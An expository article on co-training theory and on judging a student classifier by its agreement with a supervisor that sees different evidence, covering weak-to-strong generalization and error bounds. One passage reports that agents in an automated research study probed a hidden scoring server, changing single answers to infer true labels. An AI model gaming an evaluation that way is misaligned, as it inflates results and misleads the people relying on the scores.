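# Certifying a student model by its agreement with a supervisor who sees different evidence

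## Judging a student without an answer key

A classifier is a program that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Many classifiers are students, meaning that they learn from examples labelled by a supervisor, which may be a person or another model. A student may copy its supervisor's mistakes, but it may also become more accurate than its supervisor, particularly if it has knowledge or evidence that the supervisor lacks. Researchers normally check by comparing both with an answer key, a set of cases whose true labels are known. Without a key, they can only count how often student and supervisor agree. The theory of co-training, a 1998 method for learning from two separate kinds of evidence, describes when that count limits how often the student and the supervisor can each be wrong.

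Siding with the supervisor in every disagreement is a poor rule, even when the supervisor is an expert. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote for AI systems. The grading had rejected every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol at these questions. The physicists attributed 86 of the failures to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. The 86 don't all show that the model was right, because some of those questions were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption and so had no single right answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a milder problem in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations. After the final runs, they discovered that two of the problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the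 grading key allows for the different choices the agents made.

The models in these tests had not trained on the disputed answers, so they are not strictly students, but the difficulty is the same. Someone had to redo the physics to settle who was right, and a typical problem in the collection of Chandra and colleagues takes a world expert up to about a day. The audit of Humanity's Last Exam also covered only questions that the model had apparently failed, so it did not check cases where the model's answer matched a wrong key.

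With two possible labels, every case falls into one of four groups. The table gives three invented scenarios for 1,000 cases.

| Case | What an observer sees | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Agreement | 880 | 880 | 600 |
| Student right, supervisor wrong | Disagreement | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Student wrong, supervisor right | Disagreement | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | Agreement | 20 | 20 | 300 |

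An observer without a key counts 100 disagreements in all three scenarios. In scenario A, the student is wrong on 3% of cases and the supervisor on 11%. In scenario B, these figures are reversed. In scenario C, both are wrong on 35% of cases, mostly where they agree. Exchanging the class names throughout scenario A would make the classifiers both wrong on 880 cases and both right on 20, but the disagreement count would still be 100. Resolving this ambiguity, called the label swap, requires either a few true labels or some prior reason to think that the classifiers do better than chance.

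Shared mistakes on the scale of scenario C do occur among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they had both answered wrongly. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time. Pairs of more accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so better models may make the problem worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models failing a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

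### Terms and notation

Y is the true label of a case, W is the supervisor and S is the student. There are two possible labels unless stated otherwise. A classifier's error rate is the probability that it mislabels a case drawn at random from the population of interest. The supervisor's error rate is e_W and the student's is e_S. The disagreement rate D is the probability that S and W give different labels, and the agreement rate is 1 − D.

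A little algebra on the four groups shows what D leaves open. Let b be the share of cases on which only the supervisor is wrong, c the share on which only the student is wrong, and d the share on which both are wrong. Then

e_W = b + d, e_S = c + d, D = b + c, e_W − e_S = b − c.

The student is the better of the two exactly when b exceeds c, and D is their sum. So the error rates can differ by at most D, in either direction. The joint errors d do not enter D at all. (With three or more labels, two wrong answers may also differ from each other, and some of d then shows up as disagreement.)

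A view is the part of a case's evidence that one classifier receives as input. The supervisor's view is x1 and the student's is x2. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) used web pages as their main example. One view was the words on the page, and the other was the words in links pointing to it. They also suggested television broadcasts, where one classifier might recognise the US president's face in the picture and another his voice on the soundtrack.

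The two views are conditionally independent given the label if, once the true label is known, one view carries no further information about the other:

P(x1, x2 | Y) = P(x1 | Y) · P(x2 | Y).

Conditional independence requires that the two views be related only through the label. Among faculty pages alone, the link text should not help predict the page text. Useful views are never independent overall. For example, a link that reads "my advisor" makes the phrase "research interests" more likely to appear on the linked page, because both phrases suggest a faculty member's page.

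If the views satisfy this condition, then within each class the probability that both classifiers are wrong is the product of their separate probabilities of being wrong. This holds on new cases even though the student learned everything from the supervisor's labels, because after training the student is fixed and its output depends only on x2. On the cases it trained on, the student may have memorised the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so D has to be measured on new cases.

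The error covariance κ measures how far joint mistakes exceed what the product of the two error rates predicts:

κ = P(both wrong) − e_W · e_S.

In scenario C the product is 12.25% and the joint errors are 30%, so κ is 0.1775. κ can be nonzero even under conditional independence. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and each classifier independently misses 20% of the positive cases and never errs on negatives. Each then has an overall error rate of 10%, and the product of the two rates is 1%. But both are wrong on 4% of the positives, which is 2% of all cases. κ is positive here because positives are harder for both classifiers. Under conditional independence, κ is zero only if at least one classifier has the same error rate in both classes.

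Guarantees in this field usually take the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form, which goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). Under a PAC guarantee, the classifier's error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at most one draw in a hundred, on average, would produce a classifier that is wrong on more than 5% of cases. The guarantee does not establish whether the classifier is right on any particular case.

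In what follows, a certificate is a statement that e_S is below a given level, or below e_W, with a given confidence and under given assumptions. Sampling error in D is easy to reduce, since unlabelled cases are usually inexpensive. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the disagreement rate in 10,000 fresh cases lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true D with 95% confidence. That confidence accounts only for chance in which cases are drawn. If a certificate assumes that the views are conditionally independent and they are not, it can be wrong every time, however many cases are used. An audit sample, a small set of cases with known true labels, is one way to test such an assumption.

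### The co-training procedure

Blum and Mitchell wanted to find course home pages among 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments, using very few hand-labelled examples.

1. Start with 12 labelled pages, 3 of them course home pages and 9 not, and a pool of 75 unlabelled pages.
2. Train one classifier on the page words of the labelled examples and a second on the link words.
3. Let each classifier pick from the pool the one page that it most confidently labels a course home page and the three that it most confidently labels as something else.
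4. Add these pages to the labelled set, with the labels that the classifiers gave them, and refill the pool with eight new pages.
5. Return to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

By the end, the two classifiers have added at most 240 examples to the original 12. The one-to-three ratio of course pages to other pages roughly matches the data, in which 22% of pages were course pages. An earlier version that let the classifiers choose from all the unlabelled pages at once did worse, presumably because the small pool forces them to pick more typical pages.

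The procedure works by having one classifier label the examples that are easy from its view and pass them to the other. For example, a page with an unusual layout may have an obviously worded link pointing to it. The link classifier labels the page confidently, which gives the page classifier an example it could not have labelled itself. If both classifiers read the same words, each could already have predicted most of the labels the other supplied.

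Blum and Mitchell supported the method with a test on the pages and a learning theorem that assumes conditional independence. The assumption seemed to them a plausible starting point because a page and a link to it are usually written by different people, but they added that their theorem could be read as a reason to doubt the assumption. It could fail if, for example, courses at one university share a numbering style that appears both in the links and on the pages. The two views would then be dependent even among course pages.

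Co-training is still in use. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) uses a language model to label the unlabelled texts, then weights the examples to keep two classifiers from becoming too similar. In Blum and Mitchell's version, each classifier teaches the other. With a supervisor W and a student S, teaching goes only one way. W labels cases from x1, S learns to predict those labels from x2, and W does not change.

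### Weak-to-strong generalization

A finding about language models has increased interest in students that outdo their supervisors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) defines weak-to-strong generalization as occurring when a more expressive student, trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels, predicts better than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setting in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new cases, and trained a larger model on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the small model's accuracy and GPT-4's accuracy when trained on true labels. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models,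 students usually recovered only about a tenth. Li and Cai explain that a student can improve on its labels partly because it inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, and found that for students trained in the plain way, agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. That is a sign of copying. If a supervisor is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of all cases. In these experiments both models read the same text, so they did not see different evidence.

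All of these measurements needed an answer key. So did the more recent *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent better training methods. On a set of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97% within five days. (One of the agents' best methods gave no measurable gain when the team tried it with a production-scale model.) The agents could improve so quickly because a server scored each attempt against hidden true labels. Some agents changed a single answer, resubmitted, and worked out the true label from the change in score. Burns and colleagues note that tasks beyond human ability to evaluate will have no true labels to score against.

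Without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot show whether a student is better than its supervisor. Li and Cai prove this for students that are linear in their training labels and predict numbers rather than classes. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students but different true labels. In one world, a particular student's mean squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Any procedure that uses no true labels will, in at least one of these worlds, be wrong at least half the time about whether the student or the supervisor has the lower error, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The construction does not restrict how the errors of student and supervisor are related, as an assumption of conditional independence would.

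### Two questions about agreement

If the supervisor and student judge from separate evidence, their agreement may put an upper limit on e_S. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester derived a bound of this kind in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, and the bound justifies using agreement as a training objective.

Even if agreement puts a limit on the student's error rate, that limit does not by itself show that the student is more accurate than the supervisor (e_S < e_W). A student with a certified error rate below 5% may still be worse if the supervisor is wrong on only 3% of cases. High agreement would make a low limit on e_S possible, but it also restricts how much better the student can be. The two error rates can differ by no more than the disagreement rate D, so a student that agrees with its supervisor on 99% of cases can be better by at most one percentage point.

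## How a student can learn the truth from a supervisor who sees different evidence

Wrong labels do little lasting harm if they are random. If a typist accidentally swaps one label in five, a student that sees many similar cases can go with the majority label and end up more accurate than the labels it learned from. A supervisor's mistakes are rarely random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a weaker model's label is a fixed function of its input, so on any given input it is either always right or always wrong. If the student reads the same input as the supervisor, more copies of a mislabeled input do not help, because each has the same wrong label.

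In Blum and Mitchell's theorem, the supervisor's mistakes are just as systematic, but they depend on evidence that the student does not see, so they look random to the student, like the typist's mistakes.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that either view alone determines the label, that the views are conditionally independent given the label, and that some algorithm can learn the correct rule for x2 from randomly corrupted labels. Under these assumptions, a student can learn that rule to any desired accuracy from unlabelled cases alone, given a supervisor W that reads x1 and is at least slightly informative.

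"Slightly informative" has an exact meaning, which uses three quantities:

- p = P(Y = 1), the share of cases that are truly positive
- c = P(W = 1), the share of cases that W labels positive
- q = P(Y = 1 | W = 1), the share of W's positive labels that are right

W is "weakly useful" if c ≥ τ and q ≥ p + τ for some margin τ that is not vanishingly small. So W has to label at least a fraction τ of cases positive, and the share of those cases that are actually positive has to exceed the share among all cases by at least τ.

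In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 web pages are course home pages. The supervisor reads only the links to a page and labels it a course page if a link contains the word "homework".

| | W labels it "course" | W labels it "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Other pages | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Here p = 0.2, c = 0.1 and q = 0.6. The supervisor gets 180 pages wrong, only slightly fewer than the 200 it would get wrong by calling every page "other".

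The proof turns W's labels into ordinary random noise.

1. Work out how often W errs in each class. By Bayes' rule, W labels a share qc/p of the true positives as positive, so it misses a share α = 1 − qc/p. It wrongly labels a share β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p) of the negatives as positive. In the example, α = 0.7 and β = 0.05.
2. Bring in the student's view. Under conditional independence, W's label has nothing to do with x2 among the positives, so W misses a share α of them at every value of x2. The same goes for β among the negatives. A course page full of the words "lecture" and "exam" has a 70% chance of getting the wrong label, and so does a course page with hardly any text. Random errors with one rate per class go by the name of class-conditional noise.
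3. Add the two rates: α + β = 1 − qc/p + (1 − q)c/(1 − p) = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)). In the example, this is 1 − (0.1 × 0.4)/0.16 = 0.75.
4. Bound the sum. Both c and q − p are at least τ, and p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so α + β ≤ 1 − 4τ². The sum is below 1 for every weakly useful supervisor.
5. Even out the rates. Standard noise-tolerant algorithms expect a single error rate below one half. Since α is the larger rate in the example, turn each of W's negative labels into a positive one at random with probability (α − β)/(1 + α − β), which is 39%. Both classes then have the error rate α/(1 + α − β), or 42%. This rate is below one half exactly when α + β < 1.
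6. Run the noise-tolerant algorithm on the student's view and the adjusted labels.

Only the sum of the two error rates matters, so W can be wrong about most of the positives if it is right about nearly all the negatives. If the sum were exactly 1, W's labels would give no information about the class. If it were above 1, the student would learn the correct division but with the class names swapped, which is the label swap again.

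Step 5 uses α and β, which are usually unknown. With m training cases, Blum and Mitchell therefore train one student for each possible number of flipped labels, from 0 to m, and compare the m + 1 students on separate cases.

### Why the student can overtake its supervisor

Steps 1 and 2 also show what the student has to work with. Among cases with a given x2, the share that W labels positive is

P(W = 1 | x2) = β + (1 − α − β) · P(Y = 1 | x2).

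The student can estimate the left-hand side because it involves only x2 and W's labels. In the example, W labels 30% of pages positive when their text is typical of course pages and 5% when it is not. With enough data, the student can classify a page as a course page if W labels more than 17.5% of pages with similar text positive, a cutoff halfway between the two rates. If the text determines the class, this student makes no mistakes, even though W is wrong on 18% of pages.

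Ordinary training would not produce that student. A student that tries to match W's labels as often as possible would call a page positive only if W gave that kind of page a positive label at least 50% of the time. No kind of page reaches that cutoff, so the student would call every page "other" and be wrong on 20% of pages, which is worse than the supervisor. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) shows that this kind of noise moves the cutoff without changing how cases are ranked.

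One way to avoid the misplaced cutoff is to change the measure of agreement. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, take the share of W's positive labels that the student rejects and the share of W's negative labels that it rejects, and average the two. If u is the share of W's positive labels that are wrong and v the share of its negative labels that are wrong, then

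balanced disagreement = (1 − u − v) · balanced error + (u + v)/2,

where the balanced error is the average of the student's true error rates in the two classes. As long as u + v is below 1, the student with the lowest balanced disagreement also has the lowest balanced error, whatever u and v are. In the example, a student that calls everything "other" scores 50% and a perfect student scores 28%. The score therefore picks out the better student, although without u and v it does not reveal how good that student is. Menon and colleagues credit Blum and Mitchell with the result for class-conditional noise.

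A student needs more pages to learn from a poor supervisor, because it has to detect the difference in how often the two classes get W's positive label, which is 1 − α − β. If the difference is 25 percentage points, as in the example, then by Hoeffding's inequality 148 pages of one kind are enough to tell with 99% confidence which class they belong to. A difference of 2.5 points raises that number a hundredfold.

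The student's own evidence, however, limits how accurate the student can become. Blanchard and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where x2 does not fully determine the label. Their main extra condition is, roughly, that each class includes some cases whose class is almost certain given x2. The student's error rate then approaches the lowest rate that x2 allows, which may be higher than the supervisor's. For example, if the best possible classifier using only the page text would be wrong on 19% of pages, no amount of data will bring the student's error rate down to the supervisor's 18%.

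Under the same condition, the student can also estimate the supervisor's error rates without any true labels. The highest share of positive labels that W gives to any kind of page is 1 − α, and the lowest is β. These extremes are hard to estimate from limited data. Blanchard and colleagues tested two methods on handwritten 3s and 8s, where 10% of the examples labelled as one digit and 25% of those labelled as the other were wrong. Estimating these rates from the extremes gave 11% and 6%, while a method based on the trade-off between the two kinds of error gave 13% and 26%. The noise in these trials was random by design, which is the favourable case.

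### Independence after training

A student trained on W's labels might seem bound to share W's mistakes. But on new cases in the same class, its errors are no more common where W is wrong than where W is right. Once training is over, W gives a certain label a exactly when x1 falls in a certain set A, and S gives a label b exactly when x2 falls in a certain set B. Conditional independence applies to every such pair of sets, so

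P(W = a, S = b | Y) = P(W = a | Y) · P(S = b | Y).

B depends on the training data, but a new case is drawn independently of that data, so we can treat B as if it had been chosen in advance. The argument holds for any training method, even one that memorises every wrong label in the training set.

So the student cannot copy W's individual mistakes if nothing in its own view identifies them. Suppose one professor puts the word "homework" in links to research notes, and W therefore labels the notes as course pages. If the text of the notes looks like that of any other non-course page, the student cannot single them out. But if all of this professor's pages share an unusual template, the student can learn to label pages with that template as course pages, and will repeat the mistake on the next set of notes. The template then helps predict the links even when the class is known, so conditional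 independence fails.

The student can still learn the supervisor's tendencies when they affect a whole class. For example, the student that calls everything "other" learned W's tendency to miss course pages and made it worse.

New cases also must not have influenced the student in any way, including the choice of which student to keep. If a researcher trains 1,001 students and keeps the one that does best on a test set, the researcher needs another set to measure how often that student agrees with W.

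### The web-page experiment

To test co-training, Blum and Mitchell held back 263 of their 1,051 pages and averaged the results over five random splits. Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate clue. A combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the two views. The table gives the percentage of test pages each classifier got wrong.

| | Page words | Link words | Combined |
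|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| After co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

Labeling every page "other" would have been wrong 22% of the time. Co-training cut the page classifier's errors from about 34 test pages to 16. The link classifier improved by only about two pages, perhaps because links contain too few words to indicate the category well.

The page classifier started slightly worse than the link classifier and got up to half of its new labels from it, but finished with about half the link classifier's error rate. The theorem would lead us to expect this when a student's view is richer than its supervisor's.

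The experiment does not isolate that effect, though, because the page classifier also trained on labels that it had assigned itself. The link classifier selects its most confident pages using link words alone, so under conditional independence, the text of the course pages it picks is still a random sample of course-page text. The page classifier selects pages whose text it already classifies confidently, so the text of its picks is not a random sample. Blum and Mitchell also caution that they used one data set and one category, and that further experiments are needed to establish what caused the improvement.

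### A suspiciously strong assumption

In a footnote, Blum and Mitchell give a reason to doubt their assumption of conditional independence. A labelling is compatible with the data if a rule for x1 and a rule for x2 can both produce it. Under conditional independence, only four labellings are compatible: the true one, the true one with the class names exchanged, "everything is positive" and "everything is negative".

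This is because the views are independent within each class, so the links to one course page could also have occurred with the text of any other. Rules that never disagree must therefore give all course pages the same label. By the same argument, all the non-course pages must share a label. That leaves two possible labels for each class, or four labellings in total. A weakly useful supervisor supplies the small hint needed to choose among them.

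This would mean that a university's web pages divide into two groups in only one way, and that a computer could discover that division without labels. But the same pages also divide into faculty pages and the rest, or student pages and the rest. In the experiment, the class "other" held everything that was not a course home page. If it included both faculty and student pages, then even within that class a link reading "my advisor" would make the words "research interests" more likely on the page, so the views would be dependent given the label.

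Co-training still worked on these pages, so the method can probably help even when the assumption does not hold exactly. A certificate depends more on the assumption, because it needs it to calculate a number and not just to get an improvement. Blum and Mitchell left open how far one could relax the assumption and still prove anything.

### What the assumption saves by itself

Co-training theory makes strong assumptions and uses a large supply of unlabelled data, and either might explain why fewer labels are needed. *Supervised Learning and Co-training*, by Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, separates the two by removing the unlabelled data while keeping the assumptions that each view determines the label and that the views are conditionally independent.

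Without special assumptions, learning a rule with error rate at most ε takes about d/ε labelled examples. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is, defined as the largest number of cases that rules in the family can label in every possible way. Darnstädt and colleagues show that with conditional independence the number falls to about √(d₁d₂/ε), where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions for the two views. Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum had earlier proved that a single label is enough if there is also unlimited unlabelled data. If d, d₁ and d₂ are all 10 and ε is 1%, the three figures are roughly 1,000, 100 and 1, leaving aside constants, logarithmic factors and other features of the rule families.

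The square root arises because a learner that reads both views goes wrong only when both leave it in doubt, and within a class the two probabilities of doubt multiply. Reducing each view's doubt to about 10% is therefore enough for a joint error of 1%, and it takes far fewer labels than reducing one view's doubt to 1%. A student that reads only x2 does not get this benefit.

The saving is smaller if one class is rare. Doubt may be concentrated in that class, and the multiplication then helps less because the labelled sample contains few examples of it. The number of labels needed can grow with the inverse square root of the rare class's share, up to a limit that depends on the families of rules.

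The saving in labels can also vanish under an assumption weaker than conditional independence. Darnstädt and colleagues study box-shaped categories in d dimensions, with views that satisfy only expansion, a looser condition on how the two views are matched within a class. A learner that must answer "negative" whenever the label is in doubt then needs on the order of d/ε labels, as many as with no assumption about the views. Under conditional independence, about d/√ε would be enough.

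## How agreement between two views bounds the error of each

Blum and Mitchell's theorem guarantees that a student can learn from a weakly useful supervisor, but it gives no error rate for any particular student. In 2001, Dasgupta and colleagues published a bound on that rate that a researcher can calculate by counting agreements on unlabelled cases. The bound covers any number of classes. Its only assumption about the views is that they are conditionally independent given the label, so neither view has to determine the label.

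In one example from language, one view is a phrase, such as a name, and the other is the text around it. The label is the type of thing the phrase refers to, such as a person, an organization or a location. Conditional independence would hold exactly if a stochastic context-free grammar had produced the text, because the grammar picks the words for each slot at random, given only the slot's grammatical category. Real text fits this assumption less well.

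Suppose that one classifier reads only the names, another reads only the surrounding text, and the two nearly always agree on new cases. Under conditional independence, the label is the only thing that can connect their answers, so both sets of answers must be closely tied to the label. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise:

I(S; W) ≤ I(S; Y),

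where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, if each classifier gives two labels equally often and they disagree on 5% of cases, then S's answers carry 0.71 bits of information about W's. They must therefore carry at least 0.71 bits about the true label, out of a possible 1.

A classifier that is always wrong about a two-way choice carries as much information as one that is always right, so information alone doesn't establish accuracy. The theorem derives an error rate from agreement and accounts for both possibilities.

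### The theorem

Dasgupta and colleagues state their result for partial rules, which are classifiers that may abstain instead of giving a label. The error rate of a partial rule is the share of its labels that are wrong. A classifier that never abstains is a special case.

Let there be k possible labels. For each label i, the theorem uses the following quantities:

- n_i is the number of unlabelled cases on which W answers i and S gives any answer at all.
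- d_i is the share of those n_i cases on which S answers something other than i.
- ε_i = √[(B ln 2 + ln(2k/δ)) / (2n_i)] is an allowance for sampling error. B is the number of bits needed to write down both classifiers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.
- γ_i = 1 − 2d_i − 2ε_i is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, with a further deduction for sampling error. It is the adjusted margin of agreement.

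The map f takes each true label y to the answer that S gives most often on cases of that class. If S is reasonably accurate, f(y) is y. If S has the two class names swapped, f swaps them.

The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of unlabelled cases, every pair of rules for which all the margins γ_i are positive has two properties. First, f is a permutation, meaning that S's most common answer is different for each class. Second, for every label i,

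P(S ≠ i | f(Y) = i, S answers) ≤ (d_i + ε_i) / γ_i.

The left-hand side is S's error rate within one true class, provided we use f to match class names to S's answers.

For example, suppose a researcher tests two classifiers that always answer, W and S, on 4,000 fresh cases. W labels 2,000 of them positive and 2,000 negative, and S disagrees with 100 labels of each kind. Both classifiers were fixed before the test, so B can be set to zero, as explained below. With 95% confidence, ε_i = √[ln(80)/4,000], or 3.3 percentage points. The margin is 1 − 0.10 − 0.066 = 0.834, so S is wrong on at most 0.083/0.834, or about 10%, of the cases in each class, unless it has the class names reversed.

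The theorem needs a positive margin for every label because two classifiers can agree without being accurate. If both label every web page "other", they never disagree, but they misclassify every course page. W then never predicts "course", so n_i is zero for that label, the sampling allowance is infinite, and the theorem gives no bound.

### The proof

The proof has three lemmas, which the same numbers can illustrate.

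The first lemma limits the sampling error with a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 95% confidence, S's true rates of disagreement with W's two labels are both within 3.3 percentage points of the observed 5%, and so at most 8.3%.

The second lemma shows that f is a permutation. S answers "positive" on at least 91.7% of the cases that W labels positive. These cases are a mix of true positives and true negatives in unknown proportions. Under conditional independence, S's answer does not depend on W's label once the true class is known, so this rate is a weighted average of the rates at which S answers "positive" on true positives and on true negatives. The average is above 50%, so at least one of the two rates must be too, which means there is a class on which S usually answers "positive". By the same argument, there is a class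 on which S usually answers "negative", and it must be the other class. With k labels and k classes, the same reasoning matches each label to a different class.

The third lemma limits how much W's labels can mix the two classes. Call the class on which S usually answers "positive" the matching class. Among the cases W labels positive, the rate at which S agrees with W exceeds the rate at which it disagrees by at least 0.834. This margin, too, is an average over the two classes, weighted by their shares of these cases. The margin is at most 1 in the matching class and below zero in the other, where S usually answers "negative". The matching class must therefore make up at least 83.4% of the cases W labels positive.

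Combining the lemmas gives the bound. If S errs on a share e of the matching class, those errors make S disagree with W on at least 0.834 × e of the cases that W labels positive. S and W disagree on at most 8.3% of those cases, so e is at most 10%.

This last step gives away more than it has to. It counts no disagreement at all on the cases that W labelled positive by mistake, but on those cases S usually answers "negative" and so disagrees more than half the time. On the matching class, S disagrees less than half the time, at the rate e. The overall disagreement rate is an average of e and a number larger than e, so it can't be smaller than e. Hence

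P(S ≠ i | f(Y) = i, S answers) ≤ d_i + ε_i,

with no division by the margin. In the example, the bound falls from 10% to 8.3%. The condition that every margin is positive still applies.

A similar bound holds for all cases together. In a class where W errs at rate a and S at rate b, conditional independence makes them disagree at the rate

a + b − 2ab = b + a(1 − 2b),

which is at least b as long as b is no more than one half. The second lemma shows that b is below one half in both classes. Averaging over the classes gives e_S ≤ D, so the disagreement rate is itself an upper limit on the student's error rate. If the roles are exchanged and the margins are still positive, the same argument gives e_W ≤ D.

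### Learning with the bound and certifying with it

In 1999, Michael Collins and Yoram Singer proposed choosing the classifiers that agree most on unlabelled data, but they had no proof that this leads to accurate ones. Dasgupta and colleagues wanted to justify the method. According to *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011), Collins and Singer's Co-Boost algorithm and Steven Abney's later Greedy Agreement algorithm both explicitly try to reduce the number of cases on which the two classifiers differ.

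An algorithm of this kind may search through millions of pairs, and the pair that agrees best may do so partly by luck. The theorem still applies to that pair because it holds for all pairs of rules simultaneously. It divides the accepted chance of failure, δ, among all possible pairs, giving a pair that takes B bits to describe a fraction 2^(−B) of δ. These fractions add up to at most 1 if no complete description is the beginning of a longer one (the Kraft inequality). Complicated classifiers take more bits to describe, so they get smaller fractions and need a larger allowance for sampling error.

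This can require a lot of data. Consider two decision lists, which are ordered lists of rules such as "if the name contains 'Mr.', answer 'person'". If each list has 50 rules, and each rule uses one of 1,000 features and one of two labels, describing both lists takes about 1,100 bits. With 2,000 cases per label, the allowance would be 44 percentage points and the bound would be above 100%. Reducing the allowance back to 3.3 points would take about 350,000 cases per label. For a small neural network with a million 16-bit parameters, it would take about 5 billion cases per label.

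For certification, if both models were finished before anyone drew the test cases, the bound has to cover only one pair of models. All of δ can go to that pair, so B is zero regardless of the models' size. A student with a trillion parameters needs no more test cases than a decision list does. The student can also have trained on W's labels, as long as the test cases are new.

Suppose a researcher keeps whichever of 1,001 finished students agrees most often with W on the same 4,000 cases. The researcher can either measure the winner again on another set or adjust the allowance for the choice, which takes about 10 bits to describe. The adjustment raises the allowance from 3.3 to 5.3 points and the theorem's bound in the example above from 10% to 13%.

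Dasgupta and colleagues suggest a learning algorithm that builds two decision lists, one for each view. It starts from a few seed rules supplied by a person, then repeatedly extends whichever list abstains more often. It chooses additions that improve the margins until all of them are positive, then additions that keep the error bound low. Finally, it removes rules from the ends of the lists for as long as this lowers the bound on total error. The researchers left testing the algorithm on data to others.

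*Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) gives a more recent guarantee for learning. Under standard co-training assumptions, the classifiers' expected error shrinks geometrically with each round of exchanging labels until it reaches a minimum. Expected error is an average over possible runs of the procedure, so this guarantee would not be enough for a certificate, which has to cover the one student that a particular run produced.

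### Resolving the label swap

Agreement cannot rule out the label swap, so Dasgupta and colleagues say the best one can do with unlabelled data is to show that f is a permutation. The number of possible permutations grows from two with two classes to 3,628,800 with ten.

A few true labels are enough to choose between the two ways of naming S's classes. Suppose the bound shows that S is wrong on at most 10% of cases, or on at least 90% if the names are reversed. We can draw some cases at random, find their true labels, and keep S's class names if S is right on most of them. The chance of choosing wrongly is at most 10% with one case, 2.8% with three, and 0.9% with five. This chance adds to δ, the original bound's chance of failing, so with five labels a 95% guarantee becomes about 94%.

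On their own, those five labels are too few to reliably distinguish a student that is wrong on 10% of cases from one that is wrong on 30%. Here they are only needed to distinguish 10% from 90%, because agreement on the unlabelled cases rules out the error rates in between.

If the student is accurate enough, a single label can show which of its two classes is which. If the bound on its error is 1%, the label of one random case will match the classes to the right names at least 99% of the time. This is why some co-training algorithms need only one labelled example. The algorithm in *Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators under Weak Dependence* (2017), which learns a flat boundary between the classes, uses that example to determine which class is which and learns everything else from unlabelled data.

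With many classes, a random sample may contain no examples of the rare ones. The third lemma suggests sampling from each of W's labels instead. Among the cases that W labels i and for which S gives an answer, a share of at least γ_i (83% in the worked example) belongs to the class that matches S's answer i. A researcher can therefore find the true classes of a few such cases for each label i and match S's answer i to the majority class.

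Prior knowledge of the supervisor may make even this audit unnecessary. If S had the class names reversed in the worked example, at least 83% of W's positive labels would be wrong. Anyone who is sure that more than 17% of them are right can therefore rule out the reversal without auditing any cases. This is a weak requirement for most supervisors worth using.

### Weak supervisors

The bound is most useful when the supervisor is already good. With unlimited data there is no sampling error, and if the disagreement rate d is the same for both of W's labels, the theorem's bound becomes d/(1 − 2d). The table compares this bound with the tighter version.

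| Disagreement rate | Theorem's bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 75% | 30% |

When disagreement is 25%, the theorem's bound is 50%, which adds nothing to the second lemma's result that S's error rate in each class is below 50%. When disagreement is one third, the bound is 100%.

Suppose that W is wrong on 30% of cases in each of two equally common classes, and that S is perfect. S then disagrees with W on exactly those cases. The theorem guarantees that S's error is at most 75%, and the tighter bound lowers this to 30%, the supervisor's own error rate. As a student improves beyond its supervisor, it has to disagree with the supervisor more often, so their agreement can certify less about the student's accuracy.

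No calculation that uses only the counts of how often each pair of answers occurs can fix this. A supervisor that is always right and a student that is wrong on 30% of cases would produce the same counts. Their errors would also be conditionally independent, because a classifier that is always right has no errors to share. To tell these two possibilities apart, a researcher needs more information, such as a known value for e_W.

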